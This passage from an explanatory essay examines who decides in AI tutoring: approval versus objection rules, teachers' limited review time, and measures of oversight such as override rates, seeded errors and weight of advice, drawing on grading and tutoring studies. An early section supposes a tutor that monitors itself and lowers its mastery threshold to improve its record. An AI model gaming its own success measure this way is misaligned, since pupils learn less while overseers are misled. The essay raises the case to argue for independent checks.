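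The framework provides no metric, so it can't be used to rank two tutors by how much authority they leave students. Borchers and colleagues treat measurement as future work and suggest checking whether independent analysts code the same system in the same way. Without that check, we don't yet know whether two careful people would fill in the five steps alike. The literature review behind the framework covers only the Learning at Scale conference, so it can show a gap in that community's work but not in education research generally. The framework also concentrates on learners and treats teachers mostly as influences on the student's decision. The paper leaves the question of how to model the division of authority among teachers, families and institutions to later work.

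### Proposing, approving, carrying out, checking

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen split an organisation's decisions into four stages. People make proposals (initiation), choose which ones go ahead (ratification), carry them out (implementation) and measure how well those responsible have done (monitoring). Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that when managers don't bear a major share of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations tend to survive by giving management and control to different people. In a company, for example, executives make and carry out proposals, while a board approves the proposals and monitors the executives' performance.

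An AI tutor bears no consequences, so the case for separation is at least as strong. The tutor can propose moving a student to fractions and load the exercises, but people other than the tutor should approve the move, or at least the rule behind it, and check later whether it was a good one.

The monitoring stage is easy to forget because the rights to initiate, choose, veto and override all concern the decision itself. If a school judges its AI tutor by how many units pupils have mastered, and the tutor determines when a unit is mastered, the tutor is monitoring itself. Lowering the mastery threshold would then improve its record without pupils learning more. Teachers could check the tutor independently with a short test that they write and mark themselves, which need not cover every pupil or unit.

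Under Fama and Jensen's argument, one person can hold all four stages when that person bears the results, as the owner of a small shop does. An adult learning Spanish for a holiday is in much the same position, so there's little reason to require anyone else's approval for her choice of exercises. A ten-year-old who skips division also bears the results, but most of them arrive years later and he can't be expected to foresee them.

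### Five places to intervene

Overriding a tutor's decisions one by one is the most visible way of controlling it, and probably the least efficient. Holstein, Aleven and Rummel (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education*, describe how people and AI systems can jointly adapt teaching to students. Any party that adapts teaching, human or software, has

- goals, such as learning a subject or learning to work independently;
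- perceptual capabilities, meaning what it can sense or infer about a student;
- an action space, the set of teaching moves available to it;
- a decision policy, which links what it perceives to what it does;
- a granularity and timing, meaning how often it adapts and at what moment.

A teacher can intervene in an AI tutor's work at several points. Replacing tonight's exercise overrides one action, while raising the mastery threshold changes the policy. She could also tell the tutor that a pupil is having trouble at home, which adds to the information it has, or write her own hints, which adds to the actions it can take. Or she could change the goal, for instance by requiring the whole class to reach fractions by March.

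People often override an AI system because they have no right to set its goal. Many AI tutors let pupils move at their own pace, while schools press teachers to keep the class on schedule. Holstein and colleagues report that teachers often move slower pupils ahead manually, sometimes knowing that this may harm their learning. A tutor designed with the schedule as one of its goals could help teachers choose whom to move ahead and when, with the least harm to the pupils. Holstein and colleagues found little work on such designs in 2020.

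Their example also shows that an override can be a mistake. They suggest that future systems might help teachers reconsider goals that conflict with good practice, so that teachers and systems would influence each other. Like synergistic teaming, this does not settle who makes the final decision.

The timing of a right also matters in practice. An AI tutor that checks each step of a solution can't respond until the pupil submits the step. A teacher walking past may notice that he hasn't typed for a minute and help him sooner. Her right to intervene is useful only if she can use it then, whereas a right to change the threshold can wait until the end of term.

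### An authority table for one tutor

The table below combines these distinctions for the imaginary mathematics tutor, in a class of 30. "By when" is the deadline for using a veto or an override.

| Decision | Who initiates | Who chooses | Who may veto | Who may override | By when | If nobody acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next problem | Tutor | Tutor | Student, by skipping | Teacher | Skip: before the first answer. Teacher: any time in the lesson | The student gets the tutor's problem | Mathematics department |
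| Hint after three wrong answers | Tutor | Tutor | Student | Teacher, in person | Veto: within ten seconds. Override: while the student is on the problem | The hint appears | Mathematics department |
| Start of a new unit | Tutor, student or teacher | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher, by moving the student back | Veto: no deadline. Override: before the unit ends | The student stays in the old unit | Teacher |
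| Test score | Tutor | Tutor | Teacher | Head of department, on appeal | Veto: Friday at 5 p.m. Appeal: within two weeks | The proposed score counts | Teacher |
| Suggestion to sit with a student | Tutor | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher | During the lesson | The student gets no visit | Teacher |
| Mastery threshold | Mathematics department | Mathematics department | Head teacher | Mathematics department | Before each term | The vendor's 0.95 stays in force | Mathematics department |

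Of the table's columns, vendors' descriptions are most likely to omit what happens if nobody acts, which often determines the outcome. In the row for test scores, the teacher is answerable for a score she may never have seen. The school could instead require her approval, or admit that the department that bought the tool is answerable for scores nobody checked. In the row for new units, the student can raise the question himself, a right that many tutors don't provide. Without it, the pupil stuck at 93 per cent in the earlier example would depend on his teacher noticing him.

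In the last row, the vendor's number applies if the department forgets to discuss the threshold, but the final column doesn't list the vendor. A school might want to write the vendor's responsibility into the contract.

Filling in such a table also exposes disagreements. If the teacher and the vendor complete it separately and give different answers for hints, at least one of them is wrong about how the product works. The table records only formal authority. Finding out whether the teacher ever uses her Friday veto requires logs and observation.

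### Approval and objection

A teacher has the same veto whether an AI system must wait for her approval or may act unless she objects. But when she doesn't respond, as a busy teacher usually doesn't, the system acts only under the second rule.

Suppose the tutor makes 100 proposals, 10 of them bad, and the teacher has time to examine 20. Those 20 are typical, with 18 good proposals and 2 bad ones, and she judges them all correctly. Under the approval rule, the 18 good proposals go ahead and the 80 she hasn't examined wait. No bad proposal takes effect, but 72 good ones are held up. Under the objection rule, all 90 good proposals take effect, but so do the 8 bad ones she didn't examine.

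Which result is better depends on what a delay costs compared with a mistake. Let *b* be the share of bad proposals among those she doesn't examine, *d* the cost of delaying a good one and *h* the harm done by a bad one. For each unexamined proposal, the approval rule costs (1 − *b*)*d* on average and the objection rule costs *bh*. Approval is therefore the better rule when

*h*/*d* > (1 − *b*)/*b*.

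If one proposal in ten is bad, waiting for the teacher is justified only when a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a delay. If one in fifty is bad, a mistake has to do more than 49 times as much harm.

The objection rule is clearly better for choosing the next problem, because a poor choice wastes only a few minutes and so does waiting for approval. For a new unit, suppose moving to fractions too early sets one pupil back four days and waiting for approval delays another by one day. The ratio is then only 4, and the objection rule is still better unless more than a fifth of the tutor's proposals are bad. But if a wrong test score puts a pupil in a lower set for a year, the harm is far more than nine times that of getting the result a few days late. By this reckoning, the school in the table should wait for approval of test scores, which now take effect if nobody objects, and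 might use the objection rule for new units, which now need approval.

The calculation may be unreliable because teachers rarely know *b* and the costs are partly value judgements. Under either rule, a teacher who can pick out the doubtful cases does better than one who examines 20 typical cases. But even rough figures show why it would be a mistake to use one rule for every decision.

Either rule can work differently in practice than its wording suggests. If the software has an "approve all" button, a teacher in a hurry can accept every proposal with one click, which makes the approval rule close to the objection rule. The log is also hard to interpret under the objection rule, because it shows no response whether the teacher never opened the message or considered the proposal and decided to leave it alone. The time she has to object matters too. If the deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday, she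 has several evenings to review scores that arrive on Monday, but only fifteen minutes for the whole class if they arrive at 4.45 p.m. on Friday.

### Five seconds per decision

Requiring a teacher to approve every decision the system makes would be unworkable. If the system makes 20 decisions for each of 30 students in a lesson, such as which problem to show or whether to give a hint, it makes 600 in total. In a 50-minute lesson, the teacher would have five seconds for each decision, even if she did no teaching.

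Twenty decisions per student is a modest assumption. It means one every two and a half minutes, and a tutor that comments on each step of a solution makes many more. If examining a student's work properly takes 30 seconds, checking all 600 decisions would take five hours. A teacher who set aside ten minutes of the lesson could check 20, or one in thirty. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E*, the probability that she finds out for herself what a proposal is worth, would then be at most about 0.03. Molenaar's level 2 has teachers monitor the software throughout, so this monitoring can't mean checking each decision.

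A student sees only his own 20 decisions. Spending 30 seconds on each would take him ten minutes, a fifth of the lesson, which is a lot but possible. So a veto over small, frequent decisions is more likely to actually be used if the student holds it. He may not know enough to use it well, and thinking about each decision takes time away from mathematics, so the case for giving him the veto is strongest for choices he can understand at a glance, such as postponing a hint.

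The teacher's time is better spent reviewing rare decisions. If each pupil finishes a unit every other lesson, she reviews about 15 proposals for new units per lesson, which takes seven and a half minutes at 30 seconds each. For the other decisions, she can set rules and check a sample of the results. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, where older scales had one, and argues that designers can combine high levels of both. A teacher who sets the threshold, writes the hints and tests a few pupils each week has a good deal of control over a tutor that makes all 600 decisions by itself.

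The arithmetic gives an upper limit on review, and people may review much less than that. A teacher with 30 seconds to review a proposal may spend them on a pupil who is crying. Holstein and colleagues point out that what a teacher notices depends on how much else is competing for her attention. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human work with automation, agree with a colleague's suggestion that models based on levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

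### Tutors that plan ahead

An agentic tutor pursues a goal over several steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. It might plan three division problems, a video, a short quiz and then fractions, and change the plan as the pupil responds. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, recommend three mechanisms to keep the teacher in charge. With escalation, the tutor pauses and hands over to the teacher under defined conditions, such as a persistent misconception, excessive frustration, misuse or an especially sensitive topic. Adjustable guardrails let her change the tutor's goals, tools and degree of autonomy during the lesson. Interruptibility lets her stop the tutor's plan midway and alter it. These are design proposals, and the paper reports no trial of them.

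Escalation addresses the five-second problem by sending the teacher only selected cases, but it can easily create a queue. In a class of 30, if every pupil triggers one escalation per lesson and each takes two minutes, handling them takes an hour, which is longer than a 50-minute lesson. If only five pupils do, it takes ten minutes. The cases may also arrive together, because pupils tend to reach the hard part of a topic at about the same time. If the AI tutor pauses until the teacher responds, pupils have nothing to do, so somebody should specify what they do while they wait.

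The conditions for escalation also determine which pupils get the teacher's attention. Molenaar writes that at level 3 the technology has to detect when it works well and when the teacher must take over. An AI tutor may reliably detect ten wrong answers in a row, but it is less likely to flag a pupil who gets the right answers by a method that will fail next year. It would be sensible to let pupils call the teacher themselves and to have her review some cases that the tutor classified as routine.

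A teacher who takes over from an automated tutor after twenty minutes has to work out what the pupil has been doing before she can help. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, aims to make handovers of this kind less surprising and stressful. It proposes varying the timing of information as the situation develops, while keeping the amount of detail constant so that people know what to expect. In a classroom, that could mean telling the teacher early, always in the same short format, that a pupil may need help soon, and pausing the tutoring only if he does.

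Vetoing one step of a plan doesn't necessarily change the plan's goal. Suppose the teacher stops the tutor after the video because she wants more division. If the tutor's goal is still to reach fractions by Friday, its next plan may take the pupil there by another route. The specification therefore has to cover whether the tutor waits, resumes or makes a new plan after an interruption, and whether the teacher's objection still applies the next day. It also has to cover work in progress, since a pupil halfway through a quiz might lose his answers.

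Alternatively, the teacher could approve one whole plan for each pupil instead of 20 separate decisions. She would then have 30 items to review per lesson, or 100 seconds for each, though this again leaves no time for teaching. A good tutor also departs from its plan when the pupil does something unexpected, so the teacher's approval covers less and less of what happens as the lesson goes on. A workable rule might let the tutor swap one division problem for another but require a new approval before it changes the topic.

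When guardrails are adjustable, someone must have the right to change the allocation itself, which research on automation calls invocation authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* notes that this authority can belong to the human operator, to the computer, or to both, in which case each can suggest changes and approve the other's. It also reports that who holds this authority affects performance, workload and situational awareness, independently of which functions the system automates.

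A school's authority table also needs a row for changes to the rules themselves. If a software update can switch new units from requiring the teacher's approval to going ahead unless she objects, she keeps her veto only until the vendor changes the rule. The row might say that the vendor may propose such a change, the department decides, and the old rule stays if nobody replies.

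## How can one measure who decides in practice?

A teacher may have until 5 p.m. on Friday to reject the test scores an AI tutor proposes. To learn whether her power to reject them changes any scores, someone has to look at how she uses it. Seven measures can help, and most need only records the software already keeps.

| Measure | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions initiated | Actions of one kind that each party started, divided by all actions of that kind | A log of what triggered each action |
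| Possibility of refusal or delay | Whether a person can decline or postpone an action, and what the system does next | A trial run of the software |
| Review rate | Outputs that a person examined, divided by all outputs | A log of opened items, or observation |
| Override rate | Outputs that a person changed or rejected, divided by all outputs | The proposed and final version of each output |
| Size of edits | The difference between the two versions, in marks or characters | The proposed and final version of each output |
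| Time per decision | The time from the proposal's appearance to the person's response | Timestamps |
| Self-reported control | A person's own rating of how far they decided | A questionnaire or interview |

Borchers and colleagues suggest initiation, refusal or delay, and time as indicators that researchers could develop. All seven can mislead.

### Where simple counts go wrong

The share of actions each party initiates depends on what counts as initiating. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) lists three kinds of initiative that people and software can share: suggesting which problem to work on, determining who speaks when, and deciding how to solve the problem. A single total would not distinguish leading the conversation from choosing the problems.

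You can't tell from logs whether an exercise can be refused. If nobody refused one all term, there may be no button for it, nobody may have wanted to, or pupils may have learned that a refused exercise comes back the next day. The only way to find out is to refuse an exercise and see what happens.

A review rate depends on what counts as review. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used Anthropic's coding agent to mark the handwritten exams of 60 computer graphics students in Saudi Arabia. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, looked at every grade report before any grade counted, a review rate of 100 per cent, but independently marked only 35 of the papers (58 per cent). The system flagged 46 papers (77 per cent) for human review, mostly because their totals were within two marks of a grade boundary. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, that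 rule covers every total from 8 to 19, so a flag was little indication of whether the AI had difficulty marking the paper.

A small edit can matter more than a large one. Rewording a greeting can change forty characters, but in the supervised trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a human tutor fixed a mathematical error by changing one.

Review time is most informative when it is very short. A teacher who approves an AI's score for a long essay after two seconds hasn't read the essay, but if she takes two minutes, she may have read it or she may have been talking to a pupil. There is weak evidence that more time helps people reject wrong AI advice. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers had 10 to 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a class.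 Workers with 25 seconds went against wrong AI predictions more often, but Collins notes that the result barely reached statistical significance and that the researchers had not preregistered the analysis.

### What a 9 per cent override rate can mean

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 test scores and the teacher changes nine. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong proposals that she corrects. If she changes only wrong ones, her override rate is

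*O* = *ec*.

An override rate of 9 per cent is consistent with a system that gets 10 per cent of scores wrong and a teacher who catches 90 per cent of the errors. For every 100 scores, 1 wrong score then reaches a student. The same rate is equally consistent with a system that gets 30 per cent wrong and a teacher who catches 30 per cent of the errors, which lets 21 wrong scores through.

Teachers also change scores that were right. If *w* is the share of correct proposals that she changes, the formula becomes

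*O* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A teacher can have a 9 per cent override rate without correcting a single error. If 10 per cent of the system's proposals are wrong, this happens when she misses all of them and changes a tenth of the correct ones. A teacher who changes nine scores in a hundred at random has the same rate, however good or bad the system is. The rate depends on the share of proposals that are wrong, the share of those the teacher changes, and the share of correct proposals she changes. Collecting more months of override data doesn't help, because it still gives only one equation for these three unknowns.

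Students make the equivalent of wrongful overrides too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 46 cases, or 14.6 per cent, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. Since this was more common than following a wrong suggestion, the paper concludes that students did not over-rely on the AI. But the comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. When its advice was both incorrect and irrelevant, students followed it to a wrong answer 13 times, and ignored it and answered correctly nine times. The sample is small, but it doesn't suggest much resistance to bad advice.

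The formula also assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. In 20 of the papers that AlGhamdi marked, 116 of the 440 item marks differed from the AI's by at least half a mark. After checking these against the marking scheme, AlGhamdi overrode seven of the AI's marks but raised eight human marks to match the AI's. Most of the other differences stood because AlGhamdi found neither mark wrong. If AlGhamdi had replaced the AI's mark in all 116 cases, the override rate would have been 26 per cent, and at least eight of those overrides would have been mistakes, judging by the later check.

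### Planting known errors

One can directly measure the share of errors that a teacher catches by giving her some known errors. Exam boards in England already use a similar method, called seeding, to check their examiners. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exam regulator Ofqual, senior examiners first agree on marks for a selection of real answers. The board then mixes these answers at random into an examiner's on-screen marking, without telling the examiner which they are. An examiner whose marks are very different from the agreed ones may have to stop marking and retrain. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) adds that the student receives the agreed mark, so the test doesn't affect anyone's result.

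Those examiners don't see a proposed mark, so seeding tests only their accuracy. To test deference, a school would have to attach a wrong proposal to each answer. Suppose it plants 40 such errors among a teacher's ordinary work and she corrects 12. Her catch rate is 0.30. Rearranging the formula gives the system's error rate:

*e* = (*O* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

If she never changes a correct score, her 9 per cent override rate now implies that 30 per cent of the system's scores are wrong. If she changes 2 per cent of correct scores, it implies 25 per cent. With only forty planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent, which puts the system's error rate between 20 and 50 per cent even if she never changes a correct score. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

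A missed error can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring, which includes detecting signs of a problem, from intervention, which requires the means to act. A catch rate of 0.30 could come from a teacher who opens half of the proposals, notices 80 per cent of the errors in those, and acts on three-quarters of the errors she notices. Fewer proposals would help her open a larger share of them, a clearer view of the student's work would help her notice errors, and an easier way to reject a score would help her act on them.

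A teacher may also miss an error because she would have made the same one herself, which isn't deference. Separating the two requires other teachers to mark the same 40 answers without seeing any proposals. If these teachers get 90 per cent right but those who see wrong proposals correct only 30 per cent of them, the proposals account for most of the failures. If the unaided teachers get only 35 per cent right, the answers are just hard to mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered an experiment with such a comparison group in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*.

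Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants could consult a textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each answer. They had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). Their accuracy on practice problems was 25 to 30 per cent when they encountered errors, compared with 60 to 66 per cent in a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the gap in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. It is hard to say how much of this was deference, because people new to statistics often had no judgement to set aside. The study was also quasi-experimental,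 so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

### Suspicion and discernment

A school could raise its teachers' catch rate by telling them to distrust the software. They would then probably change more correct scores as well. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to call something wrong. It measures the ability as

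*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*w*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A teacher who catches 30 per cent of errors and changes 2 per cent of correct scores has a *d*′ of 1.53. So does a teacher who catches 60 per cent and changes 10 per cent. The second is more suspicious but no better at telling good scores from bad ones. If one score in ten is wrong, her override rate is 15 per cent against the first teacher's 4.8, and nine of every 15 changes she makes are to scores that were already right.

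Collins describes a similar pattern in a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Every condition that made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its correct ones, and overall performance hardly changed. A fair test therefore has to include correct proposals as well as planted errors.

The number of planted errors also matters. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, then reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58 per cent. Collins argues that it was reasonable for participants to follow an AI they had good reason to think was right 85 per cent of the time. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, with deliberately flawed AI recommendations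 on six. Results from a task with so many errors may not apply to a tool that is wrong one time in fifty, because people have less reason to check such a tool.

The errors should also reach everyone at the same rate. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots that sometimes gave plausible but false answers without an on-screen warning. The software produced these answers when it rated a student's instructions to the chatbot as poor. This may be a good way to teach students about AI errors, but it would not allow a fair comparison of their vigilance, since students who wrote worse instructions saw more errors.

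### Weight of advice

Planted errors test what a teacher does with bad proposals. Weight of advice measures how far any proposal moves her:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 8 out of 10, sees that the software proposes 5, and settles on 6. Her weight of advice is (6 − 8) / (5 − 8) = 0.67, where 0 means she kept her own mark and 1 means she adopted the software's. The log would record an override because 6 is not 5, although she moved two-thirds of the way to the software's mark.

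The weight the teacher gives the software's proposal can be calculated only if she records her own mark of 8 before she sees the proposed 5. With just the proposal and her final mark of 6, nobody can tell whether the software moved her from 8 to 6 or whether she would have given 6 anyway, in which case the weight is 0. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes the same point about people estimating apartment prices with a model's help. A final estimate close to the model's may have been close from the start. Asking the teacher afterwards is a poor substitute, because seeing the 5 may have changed her memory of what she first thought.

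Researchers use a three-stage procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which people make a first judgement, see the advice, and make a final judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applied it to yes-or-no predictions, where people cannot move partway towards the advice. For such decisions, one can count how often people switch when their first answer differs from the advice. The paper also measured people's confidence before and after the advice.

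Recording a first judgement may itself make a teacher more independent. Pitts and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompting people to think before accepting AI recommendations reduced over-reliance. Weight of advice may therefore understate how much she relies on the software in a normal week, when she sees the proposal from the start. Randomly assigning teachers to see the software's proposals immediately or not at all avoids this problem, because nobody has to record a first mark. Suppose the average mark for a set of essays is 7.4 from teachers who see no proposals, 5.9 from the software, and 6.5 from teachers who see its proposals immediately. Seeing the proposals moved the teachers' average mark (6.5 − 7.4) / (5.9 − 7.4) = 0.6 of the way towards the software's.

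*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the formula works poorly when the advice is close to the first judgement. A teacher who starts at 8, sees 7.5 and settles on 7 gets a weight of 2, and if the software also proposes 8, the weight is undefined. Some researchers use absolute differences, which creates another problem. A teacher who starts at 8, sees a 7 and moves to 9 gets a weight of −1 under the formula above but 1 with absolute differences, as if she had adopted the software's mark.

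The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. A department's average of 0.5 could mean that every teacher moves halfway towards the software's advice, or that half of them ignore it and half copy it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reports separately how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did. People responded more to AI advice than to human advice on three of its four tasks, but more to human advice on the fourth, which was about sarcasm.

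A high weight can be justified. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models people as weighting each source by how precise they believe it to be, so a weight *v* implies that they consider the advice *v*/(1 − *v*) times as precise as their own judgement. Under this model, the teacher with a weight of 0.67 considers the software's advice about twice as precise as her own judgement. Weight of advice doesn't measure the software's accuracy, so it can't show whether she is right.

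### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring effective authority mainly means estimating how often the student's outcome would differ without the human's involvement. When proposals take effect unless the teacher changes them, the override rate is an imperfect measure of this. If the teacher changes nine scores in a hundred, those nine would have been different without the teacher, but changing a 71 to a 72 may leave the student with the same grade in the same class. The teacher may also have influenced the other 91 scores by writing the marking criteria. An analyst therefore has to specify which outcome counts and which part of the human's work to imagine removed.

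A court experiment shows how random assignment can measure the software's part in decisions too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent of those where the judge didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Someone with records of only the first group might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had decided three cases in four.

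That is a net figure, so more decisions may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The share of cash bail decisions was almost the same in both groups, at about 25 per cent, so comparing totals would have missed the effect. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

A school could measure how much a teacher influences decisions by sending the AI tutor's proposals to the teacher for a randomly chosen group of pupils and letting them take effect without review for the rest. After a month, the school would compare which units the two groups had reached and how they did on a test. Skipping the teacher's review is easy to justify for practice problems and perhaps for new units, but much harder for exam grades.

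With parallel decisions, a person and the system judge the same work separately, so no student is left to the software alone. The analyst then counts how often the outcome would have differed. AlGhamdi marked the 35 papers before seeing any of the AI's marks. On the 20 papers used to measure agreement, the two totals differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, with the AI's total averaging 0.68 higher. These figures include later corrections, which brought some of the marks closer together. A quarter of the item marks initially differed by half a mark or more, but the effect on a student's total was usually small. The number of papers that would have received a different grade matters most to students.

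Some of that difference arises because people don't always give the same paper the same mark twice. AlGhamdi had the AI mark 15 other papers again a week later, and none of them changed grade. A second round of marking by the lecturer would show how much of the gap between the lecturer and the AI comes from the lecturer's own variation.

Douer and Meyer propose a formula for the human's share in a decision. If *X* is the human's choice and *Y* the system's classification, the share is

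*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the human's choices, a measure of how uncertain they are, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the system's judgement. If an AI tutor judges half of the pupils ready for fractions, and the teacher follows its judgement nine times out of ten whether it judges a pupil ready or not, *H*(*X*) is 1 bit and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.47 bits. Her share is then 47 per cent. If she follows it 99 times out of 100, her share is 8 per cent.

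This formula measures how far a teacher's choices depart from the system's, which isn't the same as control. A teacher who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 per cent. A teacher who examines every case and finds that the system is always right scores zero, even if she would have stopped any mistake. Planting errors in the system's output would distinguish her from a teacher who never checks.

A larger human share can also make decisions worse. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort rectangles into long and short ones with the help of a classification system. Students who found the task hard and had an accurate system had a measured share of 46 per cent, but the best possible strategy would have given them only 12 per cent. They would have made better decisions by always following the system.

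### Comparing logs with what people report

Logs don't show whether a teacher who left a score unchanged agreed with it or had given up correcting the software. Asking her could settle that, if people can accurately report how they make decisions.

Pitts and colleagues checked this with their 50 programming students. They measured over-reliance as the share of flawed recommendations that a student followed, which corresponds to 1 − *c* above. Afterwards, the students rated their own over-reliance by answering four questions, such as whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding them. These ratings had a correlation of 0.355 with measured over-reliance, so they accounted for only about 13 per cent of its variation. Students who were more satisfied with the chatbot also tended to follow more of its flawed recommendations. That correlation was almost the same (0.348), and the one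 between trust in the chatbot and over-reliance was higher (0.441).

Douer and Meyer's experiments give only indirect evidence of how closely people's own ratings match their behaviour. The measured share and the ratings both correlated strongly with the share that their model predicted, but that doesn't show how closely they matched each other. The task was also simple, and people found out after every choice whether they had been right, which teachers and students seldom do.

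Students may also under-report their use of AI to avoid being judged for it, as *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns. They can underestimate their control as well as overestimate it. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) notes that extra control features may not make students feel more in control if they are unsure how to use them.

Little education research validates a measure of authority, and Pitts and colleagues call their own study a pilot. Borchers and colleagues suggest comparing indicators from logs with learners' reports of control, but the two can be so loosely related that a mismatch wouldn't show which one is wrong. A stricter test would be to deliberately change who decides, for instance by removing the "not yet" button for a random half of classes, and see which measures change. Time on task might not, which would be good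 evidence that it doesn't measure authority.

### Agreeing on what to count

Somebody has to code the data before there is anything to count, for example by deciding whether a hint that appeared after a pupil typed "I'm stuck" was initiated by the pupil or the tutor. Two people should code the same sample independently, and their raw agreement isn't enough. Suppose both label 90 hints out of 100 as initiated by the tutor. They would agree on 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

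κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the coders agree on 86 hints, kappa is only 0.22. AlGhamdi's comparison of human and AI marks shows how much this can matter. On one question the two gave identical marks on 60 per cent of papers, but a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements was only 0.15. On another they matched on 55 per cent and it was 0.62. AlGhamdi was also the only person who coded the accuracy of the AI's feedback, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

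Naming the decision in advance, as Borchers and colleagues recommend, guards against selective quotation. In a single term's log, pupils might have skipped 20 per cent of problems and refused 1 per cent of hints, while the teacher overrode 9 per cent of scores and nobody changed the mastery threshold. A vendor could cite the skipped problems as proof that people are in charge, and a critic could cite the unchanged threshold as proof that they aren't. The sample also needs to be chosen in advance, for the same reason. Before students had finished choosing whether to take part, AlGhamdi decided to compare every third paper, which made it impossible to pick papers that the AI had marked well.

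## Who decides what a student studies next?

When tutoring software picks a student's next topic, the teacher can often pick a different one. A trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a Carnegie Learning course that combines textbook lessons with tutoring software, provides an early record of how teachers use that option. RAND, a research organisation, ran the trial in seven American states and randomly chose which schools would adopt the course. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second. In high schools, the course had no significant effect on algebra scores in the first year but raised them by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the second.

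Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analysed the software's logs for 4,460 students at 18 of the high schools that used it. Schools got only the support that Carnegie Learning gives any customer, so the logs should reflect ordinary use. The software divides algebra into units and units into sections, and it moves a student on when it judges that she has mastered a section's skills. A teacher can move her to any other section at any time, whatever the software's estimate. Israni and colleagues call this reassignment, and it is an override in the sense used here. They counted how each section ended:

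| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 113,374 (84.7%) | 79,874 (80.8%) |
| The problems ran out and the software moved the student on | 17,561 (13.1%) | 14,477 (14.7%) |
| The teacher moved the student | 1,082 (0.8%) | 2,042 (2.1%) |
| The student stopped using the software partway through | 1,796 (1.3%) | 2,412 (2.4%) |

Teachers overrode the software in about 1 per cent of sections in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. The software's rules moved students on without mastery 16 times as often as teachers did in the first year and seven times as often in the second. Most students who moved on without mastery therefore did so because a designer had decided what should happen when the problems ran out.

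The second year's 2 per cent rate amounts to roughly one reassignment per student, because the typical student worked on about 37 sections. Reassignments were concentrated in Texas, which accounted for less than a tenth of that year's sections but about 60 per cent of its reassignments. Teachers there moved students out of about 14 per cent of sections, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. In the other states combined, the rate stayed below 1 per cent in both years.

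### Why teachers moved students

Some teachers used reassignments to help students catch up. In about 40 per cent of reassignments in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, the three states with the most reassignments, at least three-quarters of the student's classmates had finished the section by the end of that day. This fits Holstein and colleagues' report that some teachers push slower students ahead to keep the class together.

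Other teachers moved the whole class at once. In Texas in the second year, many students left the same section on the same day as their classmates. Some teachers seem to have objected to the section itself. In Michigan in the second year, 65 per cent of reassignments came from sections that at least three-quarters of the student's classmates also skipped or were reassigned from at some point.

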